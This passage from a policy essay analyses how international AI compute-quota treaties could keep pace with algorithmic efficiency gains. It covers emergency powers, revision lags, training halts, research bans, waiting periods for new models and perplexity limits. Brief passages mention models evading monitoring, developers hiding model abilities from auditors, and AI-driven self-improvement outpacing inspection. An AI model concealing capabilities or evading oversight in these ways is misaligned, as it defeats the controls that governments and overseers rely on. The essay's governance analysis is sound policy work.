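The same official could abuse the power. A cut that applies equally to everyone can still favour one side if it comes a week after one country's developer finishes a large run and a week before another's begins. Companies as well as governments could pressure the official. Scher and colleagues themselves worry that "overzealous actors" could impose misguided restrictions that inconvenience the public for little benefit.

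The draft makes the Director-General depend on the Council, which appoints the Director-General for four years, can renew the term once, can recall the Director-General and sets the budget. Council decisions need consensus, so neither government could remove a Director-General alone, but either could block a second term. This veto discourages reckless orders, but it also gives a first-term Director-General a reason to avoid any order that one of the two governments would resent. A single six-year term, with removal only for misconduct, would be better.

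Emergency orders could also spread the secret methods that prompted them. Suppose a Chinese company finds a training method that triples efficiency, and the technical body detects it. The draft requires the body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. The American government would then learn about the method, and American developers might soon use it. Drift would rise everywhere because the body had detected the method in one place. Companies that expected this would have a strong reason to hide their best methods from inspectors.

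The draft bars inspectors from removing data from a training site, requires the body to log access to the data, and denies governments access to models that other parties trained unless the owner agrees. But the Director-General may release detailed information to governments or the public if this might reduce the risk of human extinction. An emergency order should state how much efficiency has risen without disclosing the methods that raised it.

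Consent is a harder problem. A state that joins a quota agreement accepts known limits and a known procedure for changing them, but under an emergency clause it also accepts limits that an official will choose later. Only the United States and China can veto that official's actions, though the Council may invite selected other parties to its discussions.

A dissatisfied state can leave, but the draft makes leaving very hard. During the one-year notice period, the state has to surrender or disable all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and it can still face Protective Actions afterwards. These terms may keep states in the agreement, but they also give a cautious government a good reason not to join if the agreement includes a broad emergency power. Because a thirty-day order would expire eleven months before a withdrawal took effect, a state that strongly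 objected to one order would be more likely to ignore it than to leave. Scher and colleagues point to North Korea, which left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions.

These objections support a narrow emergency power rather than none. Without one, a government that feared a rival's sudden progress might sabotage the rival or abandon its own quota. The parties are more likely to accept a small, temporary cut from a body they helped to create than to accept either response.

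### Choosing the limits of the power

Drafters have to settle six questions, and the draft answers most of them broadly.

| Question | Broader answer | Narrower answer | Scher and colleagues' draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may act? | Head of the body alone | Head with an expert panel | Head alone |
| On what evidence? | The head's own judgment | Two independent direct measures | Any security risk from inaction |
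| In which direction? | Up or down | Down only | Apparently both |
| How large a change? | No limit | Measured drift, up to a set factor | No limit |
| For how long? | Until the danger passes | A fixed term | Thirty days |
| What does silence do? | Confirms the order | Cancels it | Cancels it |

Requiring a second signature from inside the body would add little protection, because the draft lets the Director-General create and disband the body's divisions. An outside panel is a better check, as long as neither large power can block it alone.

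A low maximum on the size of a cut limits abuse but may not be enough in an emergency. Suppose the body checks efficiency monthly, quotas already fall 9-fold a year by schedule, and excess drift was just under 1.6 at the last check. If efficiency then improved at ten times the historical pace, excess drift would reach about 3.3 by the next check. A maximum cut of 4-fold would cover that. It would not cover a discovery as large as the transformer, which brought an estimated 7.2-fold gain, and the two governments would have to agree on the rest of the cut. That seems acceptable, because a larger limit would let one official reduce a country's training almost to nothing.

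The hardest choice is what happens at the end of the first thirty days. The table compares four rules for a Council of two members.

| Rule | Nobody votes | One member objects | Both object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order ends unless both approve (the draft) | Ends | Ends | Ends |
| Order continues unless one objects | Continues | Ends | Ends |
| Order continues unless both object | Continues | Continues | Ends |
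| One objection reduces the cut | Continues | Continues at a lower level | Ends |

Under the draft's rule, a party that wants a loose quota only has to delay the vote. The second rule forces that party to object openly, which is a modest improvement. The European Union already uses this second rule for changes to its compute threshold. The third rule protects the cut best, but the United States and China are unlikely to accept limits they have formally rejected.

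The fourth rule is the best compromise, and it also suits ordinary revisions. Under it, if measured drift is 3, with a plausible range of 2 to 4.5, one objection would reduce the cut from a factor of 3 to a factor of 2.

Each of these rules limits how much a developer can lose from a mistaken order. A developer with an annual quota of 12 × 10²⁴ FLOP, released monthly, would lose about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 18% of the annual total, if its quota were cut to a third for 100 days. That could be a serious loss for a company in the middle of a project, so the agreement should provide for compensation.

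### A specimen clause

The following wording assumes a tolerated drift of 2 and an ordinary revision that takes three months. The numbers are judgments that negotiators could change. Each part of the wording either addresses a weakness in the existing draft or borrows from a power that already works.

1. **"The head of the quota body may lower quotas at once if four of the six members of a standing expert panel agree. The United States and China each appoint two members, and the other parties appoint two."** Neither large power can block an order through its own appointees, and neither can reach four votes without outside support. The other parties also gain a voice that they lack in the draft.

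2. **"Two independent direct measures must show excess drift above 2."** A lower reading starts an ordinary review, so the emergency power should need stronger evidence.

3. **"An order may only lower quotas. It divides every quota by the measured excess drift, and by no more than 4."** An official can't use an emergency to permit a larger run or to single out one country. Any per-run cap falls by the same factor.

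4. **"For the first thirty days, the order may also lower quotas by up to 3% a day, if measurements show that efficiency is rising that fast."** This keeps pace with growth at ten times the historical rate. Together with the previous part, it limits the total reduction to a factor of about 10.

5. **"An order continues until a revised quota binds, for at most 100 days. After thirty days, an objection by the United States or China reduces the cut to the lowest factor that the measurements support. If both object, the order ends."** Silence keeps the order in force, and 100 days leave a short margin for a three-month revision.

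6. **"An ordinary review begins on the day of the order. The body may not issue another order for the same gain in efficiency."** The American laws also connect temporary measures to permanent ones. A second order would need evidence of a further gain, so the head couldn't escape an objection by changing the figure slightly.

7. **"The body publishes its measurements and reasons, but not the training methods behind the gain. Only the panel and the arbitrators may see those methods."** Other countries can check the size of the cut without learning how to match the developer that caused it. Governments would have to give up the unfiltered access that the draft promises the United States and China, and their intelligence agencies might resist that.

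8. **"Any party may challenge an order within ten days. Independent arbitrators decide within twenty more, and the order stays in force until they do."** A decision would arrive by the end of the first thirty days. As in fishery law, a challenge alone wouldn't suspend the measure.

9. **"A run that breaks an order remains a violation after the order ends, but it does not by itself justify the use of force. If the arbitrators find an order unjustified, developers recover the training they lost, adjusted for drift."** Without the first rule, developers might ignore an order in the hope that the Council would cancel it. The second prevents one official's decision from leading directly to an attack. The adjustment matters because a FLOP returned three months later buys more capability than the one the developer lost.

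Under this clause, the order of 1 June would still set the cap at 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP. After one government objected, the cap would rise on 1 July to 5 × 10²³ rather than 10²⁴. The ordinary revision would take effect on 31 August, nine days before the order's final time limit. By then, if efficiency rose 9-fold a year throughout, permitted effective compute would be 2.6 times the intended level. That is above the tolerated factor of 2, but half the factor of 5.2 that a veto would allow under the existing draft.

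## What to do when no revision can keep pace

Every procedure for revising quotas, even one with an emergency power, fails if training efficiency rises fast enough. Drafters should work out the pace at which their own procedure would fail and decide in advance what happens then.

### Four rules on one path

Suppose efficiency triples in the first year of an agreement, matching the historical pace. AI systems then take over more of the research, and progress runs at three times that pace for a year and at ten times for the next six months. Those thirty months would bring nine years of progress at the historical pace (1 + 3 + 5), so efficiency would rise by a factor of 3⁹, or about 19,700. The final pace is fast but plausible, since Davidson and Houlden's median estimate for full automation is eight times the pace of 2020 to 2024.

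The table shows the largest drift under four rules. The three calendar rules assume no revision lag at all.

| Rule | First year | Second year | Last six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every three years | 3 | 81 | 19,700 |
| Review every year | 3 | 27 | 243 |
| Review every three months | 1.3 | 2.3 | 16 |
| Review when drift reaches 1.5, with a 14-day lag | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

After thirty months, the first three-year review has not yet taken place. Quarterly reviews are adequate for two years and then fail, and a realistic lag would make them much less effective. If each revision took three months, drift under quarterly reviews would also reach 243.

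The trigger does best because it starts reviews more often as efficiency rises faster. It would start two reviews in the first year, eight in the second and thirteen in the last six months. By then efficiency rises 1.5-fold every 14 days, so drift has already reached the trigger level again on the day each new quota takes effect, and the next review must start immediately. The quota body would be cutting quotas by a third every two weeks.

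The figure of 2.3 also depends on the body noticing the crossing immediately. If it checked once a month, drift could reach 5.7. A 14-day lag is half as long as even the one-month timetable.

### The limit set by the revision lag

Reviewing more often can't remove the delay inside each review. In the interval formula, the largest drift is e^(*g*(*T* + *L*)). As reviews become more frequent, *T* shrinks towards zero and the largest drift falls towards:

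smallest achievable drift = e^(*gL*)

On the day a quota becomes binding, the data behind it are already *L* old, and efficiency has risen by this factor over that time. The last column of the table gives the pace of efficiency growth at which this factor alone reaches 2.

| Revision lag | Drift at the historical pace | At three times | At ten times | Pace at which drift must exceed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
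| 14 days | 1.04 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 16 times historical |
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 7.6 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 2.3 | 16 | 2.5 times |

A real procedure fails sooner because *T* is never zero. With a one-month lag and a review every two months, it fails at 2.5 times the historical pace, not 7.6. The parties can calculate this number before the agreement enters into force and should write it into the text as the point at which other measures begin.

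The body can get below the limit only by forecasting, for example by scheduling reductions in advance. But forecasts are least accurate when the pace jumps. If the body expected three times the historical pace and the true pace was ten times, drift would still reach a factor of 1.9 over a one-month lag and 6.8 over three months.

### Starting with a margin

The simplest precaution is to set the quota well below the level the parties consider dangerous. A margin of *M* lasts ln(*M*) / *g*.

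| Margin | At the historical pace | At three times | At ten times | On the example path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 25 months | 8.4 months | 2.5 months | until month 16 |
| 100-fold | 50 months | 17 months | 5 months | until month 24 |

A hundredfold margin lowers the cap to a tenth of what a tenfold margin allows but lasts only twice as long. On the example path, it adds less than eight months. To cover all thirty months, the parties would need a 19,700-fold margin, which would reduce a per-run cap of 10²⁴ FLOP to 5 × 10¹⁹, about the compute used for the original transformer.

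A margin has the great advantage of protecting the parties while they argue, because it works without a measurement, a vote or a meeting. The drawback is that developers lose every useful model between the quota and the dangerous level. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up beneficial AI capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They reply that people could keep using today's systems, and that setting a threshold too high would do far more damage than setting it too low.

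The size of a margin is also hard to know, because nobody knows where the danger starts. The cap in their draft is about a fifth of the compute used to train gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. If danger began just above models like it, the margin would be fivefold. That margin would last 18 months at the historical pace, but only six months at three times that pace.

Low quotas also make cheating easier and more rewarding. A hundredfold margin below 10²⁴ FLOP brings the cap down to 10²², the size of run that the draft leaves unmonitored. The better a quota keeps up with efficiency, the more a developer gains from a hidden run. If a quota had followed efficiency perfectly down the example path, to 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a developer that secretly used 10²⁴ FLOP would get 19,700 times the permitted effective compute. A tenfold margin seems reasonable for a year or so of protection, but a hundredfold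 margin that mostly adds a few months is hard to justify.

### Halting large runs until a review is complete

Under an automatic halt, developers may not carry out any run above a set size, say a tenth of the quota, until a revised quota takes effect. The MIRI draft already lets its technical body pause a class of runs. An automatic halt would pause them without anyone having to decide.

The halt could start if the measured pace of algorithmic progress is too fast for quota revisions to keep up, or if a review misses its deadline. The second condition would change the parties' incentives, because a party that wants loose quotas normally gains from every week of delay, but under a halt it would lose training time instead.

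Algorithms would keep improving during a halt on large training runs, because developers could still run AI systems that do research, as well as small experiments, which have produced many past advances. If progress is ten times its historical pace and the review takes three months, efficiency will have risen 16-fold between the data cut-off and the end of the halt. The new quota would then be far outside a tolerance of 2 on its first day. The body would have to set a much lower quota based on a forecast, or extend the halt and face the same problem three months later. At that pace, a temporary halt easily becomes a permanent ban on large runs. Governments should decide before they sign whether they would accept such a ban.

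Under a limit, companies also keep finding better methods that they are not yet allowed to use. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call this unused progress an overhang. Other developers can steal the methods, and if the limit is relaxed or a company breaks it, capabilities can catch up very quickly. They point out that almost every proposal for slowing AI has this problem, but argue that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained earlier, and that governments could lift a limit gradually. After a halt, for instance, the body could allow runs at a quarter of the new quota, then half, testing the resulting models at each step.

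Others reject halts altogether. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to stop AI progress and resume it later from a worse position. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great and that developers can make it safe. By contrast, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the time to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless.

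Much of this dispute concerns a general pause, often by one country. A halt inside a quota agreement would bind China as well as the United States, which weakens the argument about authoritarian states as long as both countries can verify the halt. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a last resort for countries that don't trust the monitoring of each other's chips. They could switch the chips off and let rival inspectors confirm it. That would be far easier to check than a limit on training, but it would also shut down the AI services people already use.

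A party with no large run under way might also abuse the halt by dragging out the review to keep its rivals idle. The halt should therefore end after a fixed time, with quotas set at the lowest level that the evidence supports. Parties that want loose quotas would then still have a reason to finish the review on time.

### Restricting the research itself

None of these measures slows the discovery of better methods. To slow it, the MIRI draft would ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. It also provides for a list of approved techniques. If declared runs may use only methods on such a list, a new discovery doesn't let developers do more within their quota until somebody approves it. Inspectors can check this in the code that developers submit before each run. The list can't restrict secret runs, though, and a developer could save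 its discoveries to use after leaving the agreement.

A research ban can be useful even if it works imperfectly. At ten times the historical pace, a body with a one-month lag can't hold drift below 2.5. If the ban only halved the pace, that figure would fall to 1.6, and the ordinary procedure could work again.

Barnett, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, argues that governments would probably need some research restrictions to restrain AI for "more than a few months". Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Without any revision, drift after six months would be 1.7 at the slow end of that range and 7.7 at the fast end. "A few months" is therefore about right at the fast end. At the slow end, a quota with prompt reviews could last for years without research restrictions, until the runs it had to catch became too small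 to find.

Verifying a ban is difficult. Inspectors could track leading researchers, conduct interviews and rely on whistleblowers, but researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. A government may also refuse to open its classified programmes to rivals, who would then suspect secret AI research even if there was none.

There are some grounds for hope. Few people can advance the best systems, so a government would struggle to recruit many of them in secret. Barnett also points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But training methods are harder to inspect than missiles, which can be counted, because a better method may fit on a page and need only a few chips to test. Inspections could plausibly show that no large, organised programme exists, but not that nobody has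 found a better method.

Research automation makes all of this much harder, since AI systems would do most of the research and inspectors would miss them by interviewing people. Barnett notes that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. To stop AI systems from doing research, inspectors would have to monitor what models are doing on very small clusters. Deleting the dangerous model wouldn't settle the matter either, because no developer can currently prove to a rival that every copy is gone. The parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves copies of them on many chips.

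If a quota body measures progress at ten times the historical pace, models that can do much of the research almost certainly exist already. A ban that started only then would come too late to enforce well. Barnett concludes that there is no clear "point of no return" to wait for, and that governments should act early.

Acting early means accepting definite losses for an uncertain benefit. A technique that lets medical models be trained with less compute may do the same for general ones, so even a narrow ban would stop some valuable work. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement could enable some authoritarian abuse and that its inspections could leak secrets, though they consider the present course riskier. People who doubt that automation will accelerate progress much have good reason to resist such a ban. The list of approved techniques is easier to defend because it relies mainly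 on inspections that a quota needs anyway. It seems sensible to include the list from the start and let the parties debate the wider ban separately, provided they settle it before AI systems do most of the research.

### Making new models wait before they do research

Amodei proposes slowing the feedback between AI systems and AI research without halting either. The same essay outlines US legislation with "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people. After training a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, quote Amodei's description of the wait as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

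The wait sets a minimum time for each turn of the loop, so growth can't become infinite in a finite time. If each model has to help build the next, a 60-day wait allows at most six generations a year and a 90-day wait at most four. The wait doesn't limit how much each generation speeds up research. If each made research 1.5 times as fast as the last, six generations would make it about 11 times as fast and four about 5 times as fast.

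Gould and Bostock doubt that the wait would achieve much. They added it to a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group, and found that a 60-day wait for each new AI model would delay superintelligence by 126 days in total. A 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The effect is small because the company keeps using its previous AI model during the wait, and that model is only slightly less capable. Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but by these estimates the 60-day wait would provide about four months.

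In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) criticizes the 14-day version more harshly. Häggström optimistically assumes that critical capabilities are six model generations away once the loop takes off. Even if each wait delayed progress by its full length, six waits would add only 84 days. Lifland objects that many years of slowdown are necessary, far longer than the American lead over China, so a domestic law can't be enough.

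These are good reasons not to rely on the wait alone. But 60 days could be very useful to a quota body. A body with a one-month lag could test a new model and put a lower quota into force before the model started work on its successor. The wait also does little harm, because it blocks only one use of the model and doctors and programmers could still use it right away.

The main weakness is concealment, because inspectors would have to distinguish AI research from ordinary work, and a model that repairs a customer's software can also repair training code. Under Amodei's outline, outside evaluators would work inside the companies, where they could examine records of how staff use each model. It's much harder to imagine China giving American evaluators that kind of access, or the United States giving it to Chinese evaluators.

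The AI Futures Project has proposed a limit that is easier to audit. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they divide their compute, that an independent auditor check the figures, and that the share for capabilities research be capped at 15%. In their example, a company starts at 64%. They estimate very roughly that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The cap would presumably cover the compute used to run AI systems doing research, which a training quota misses. But a company that broke the cap could switch its chips back to research almost at once. Larsen and Dean consider the delay insufficient and would use the year to negotiate something more durable.

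### Limiting perplexity

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 2026 statement by company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes limiting the model rather than the research. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and suggests perplexity as the measure. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one.

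A language model reads text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model was about the tokens that actually came next. If it gave each correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as though it had been choosing among four equally likely options. In general, for *n* tokens to which the model gave probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ*:

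perplexity = (1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*))^(1/*n*)

Lower perplexity is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score 1. Pretraining loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so a perplexity of 4 is a loss of about 1.39. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) treats prediction as equivalent to compression, since a model that predicts a text well can be used to store it in fewer bits.

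Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.7, or a perplexity of about 2. Developers would agree not to cross a common limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

Such a limit would deal well with the part of the drift problem that comes from pretraining. Developers who found more efficient ways to pretrain would reach the limit with fewer FLOP but could go no further, so nobody would have to revise it to keep up with those gains. The limit would still let through gains from post-training. If these made up half of the nine years' progress on the example path, roughly the share that Ivanov found for open models, permitted capability would rise as if efficiency had grown about 140-fold, instead of 19,700-fold.

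Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December with three objections. The first is that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first.

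Kaplan also warns that companies could make a model's loss look worse without making the model less capable. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Finally, a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

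Perplexity scores aren't directly comparable between companies, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*) points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models each give a sentence a probability of 1 in 256. The first divides it into four tokens and has a perplexity of 4, while the second divides it into eight and has a perplexity of 2. The models predict equally well, but a rule against perplexity below 3 would permit only the first. An inspector can fix this by calculating the score per character on a shared text that no developer has seen.

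Larsen and colleagues think the proposal would still do some good. Auditors could read the training code and data to look for tricks, and could briefly train a model further to reveal abilities its developer had hidden. They see its neglect of post-training as a reason to add other limits. But they think it plausible that today's pretrained models are good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, that system could probably build more capable AI despite the limit.

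In *People must remain in control of the future*, the educational technologist Stephen Downes (2026) calls evolving limits a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too strong, because a limit that rises only after a developer proves its safeguards would still hold back any developer that couldn't. But the objection would be fair if each company judged its own safeguards, and Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki doesn't say who would judge them.

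Kaplan suggests tracking three things besides loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan thinks these measures could work together with Amodei's waiting period. A quota agreement could also require every run to satisfy both a FLOP quota and a perplexity limit. The perplexity limit would still constrain runs if pretraining suddenly became more efficient before a new quota was ready, and the FLOP quota would still constrain a developer that manipulated its perplexity. Counting post-training toward the quota, as the MIRI draft does, would leave companies less room to shift their efforts into reinforcement learning.
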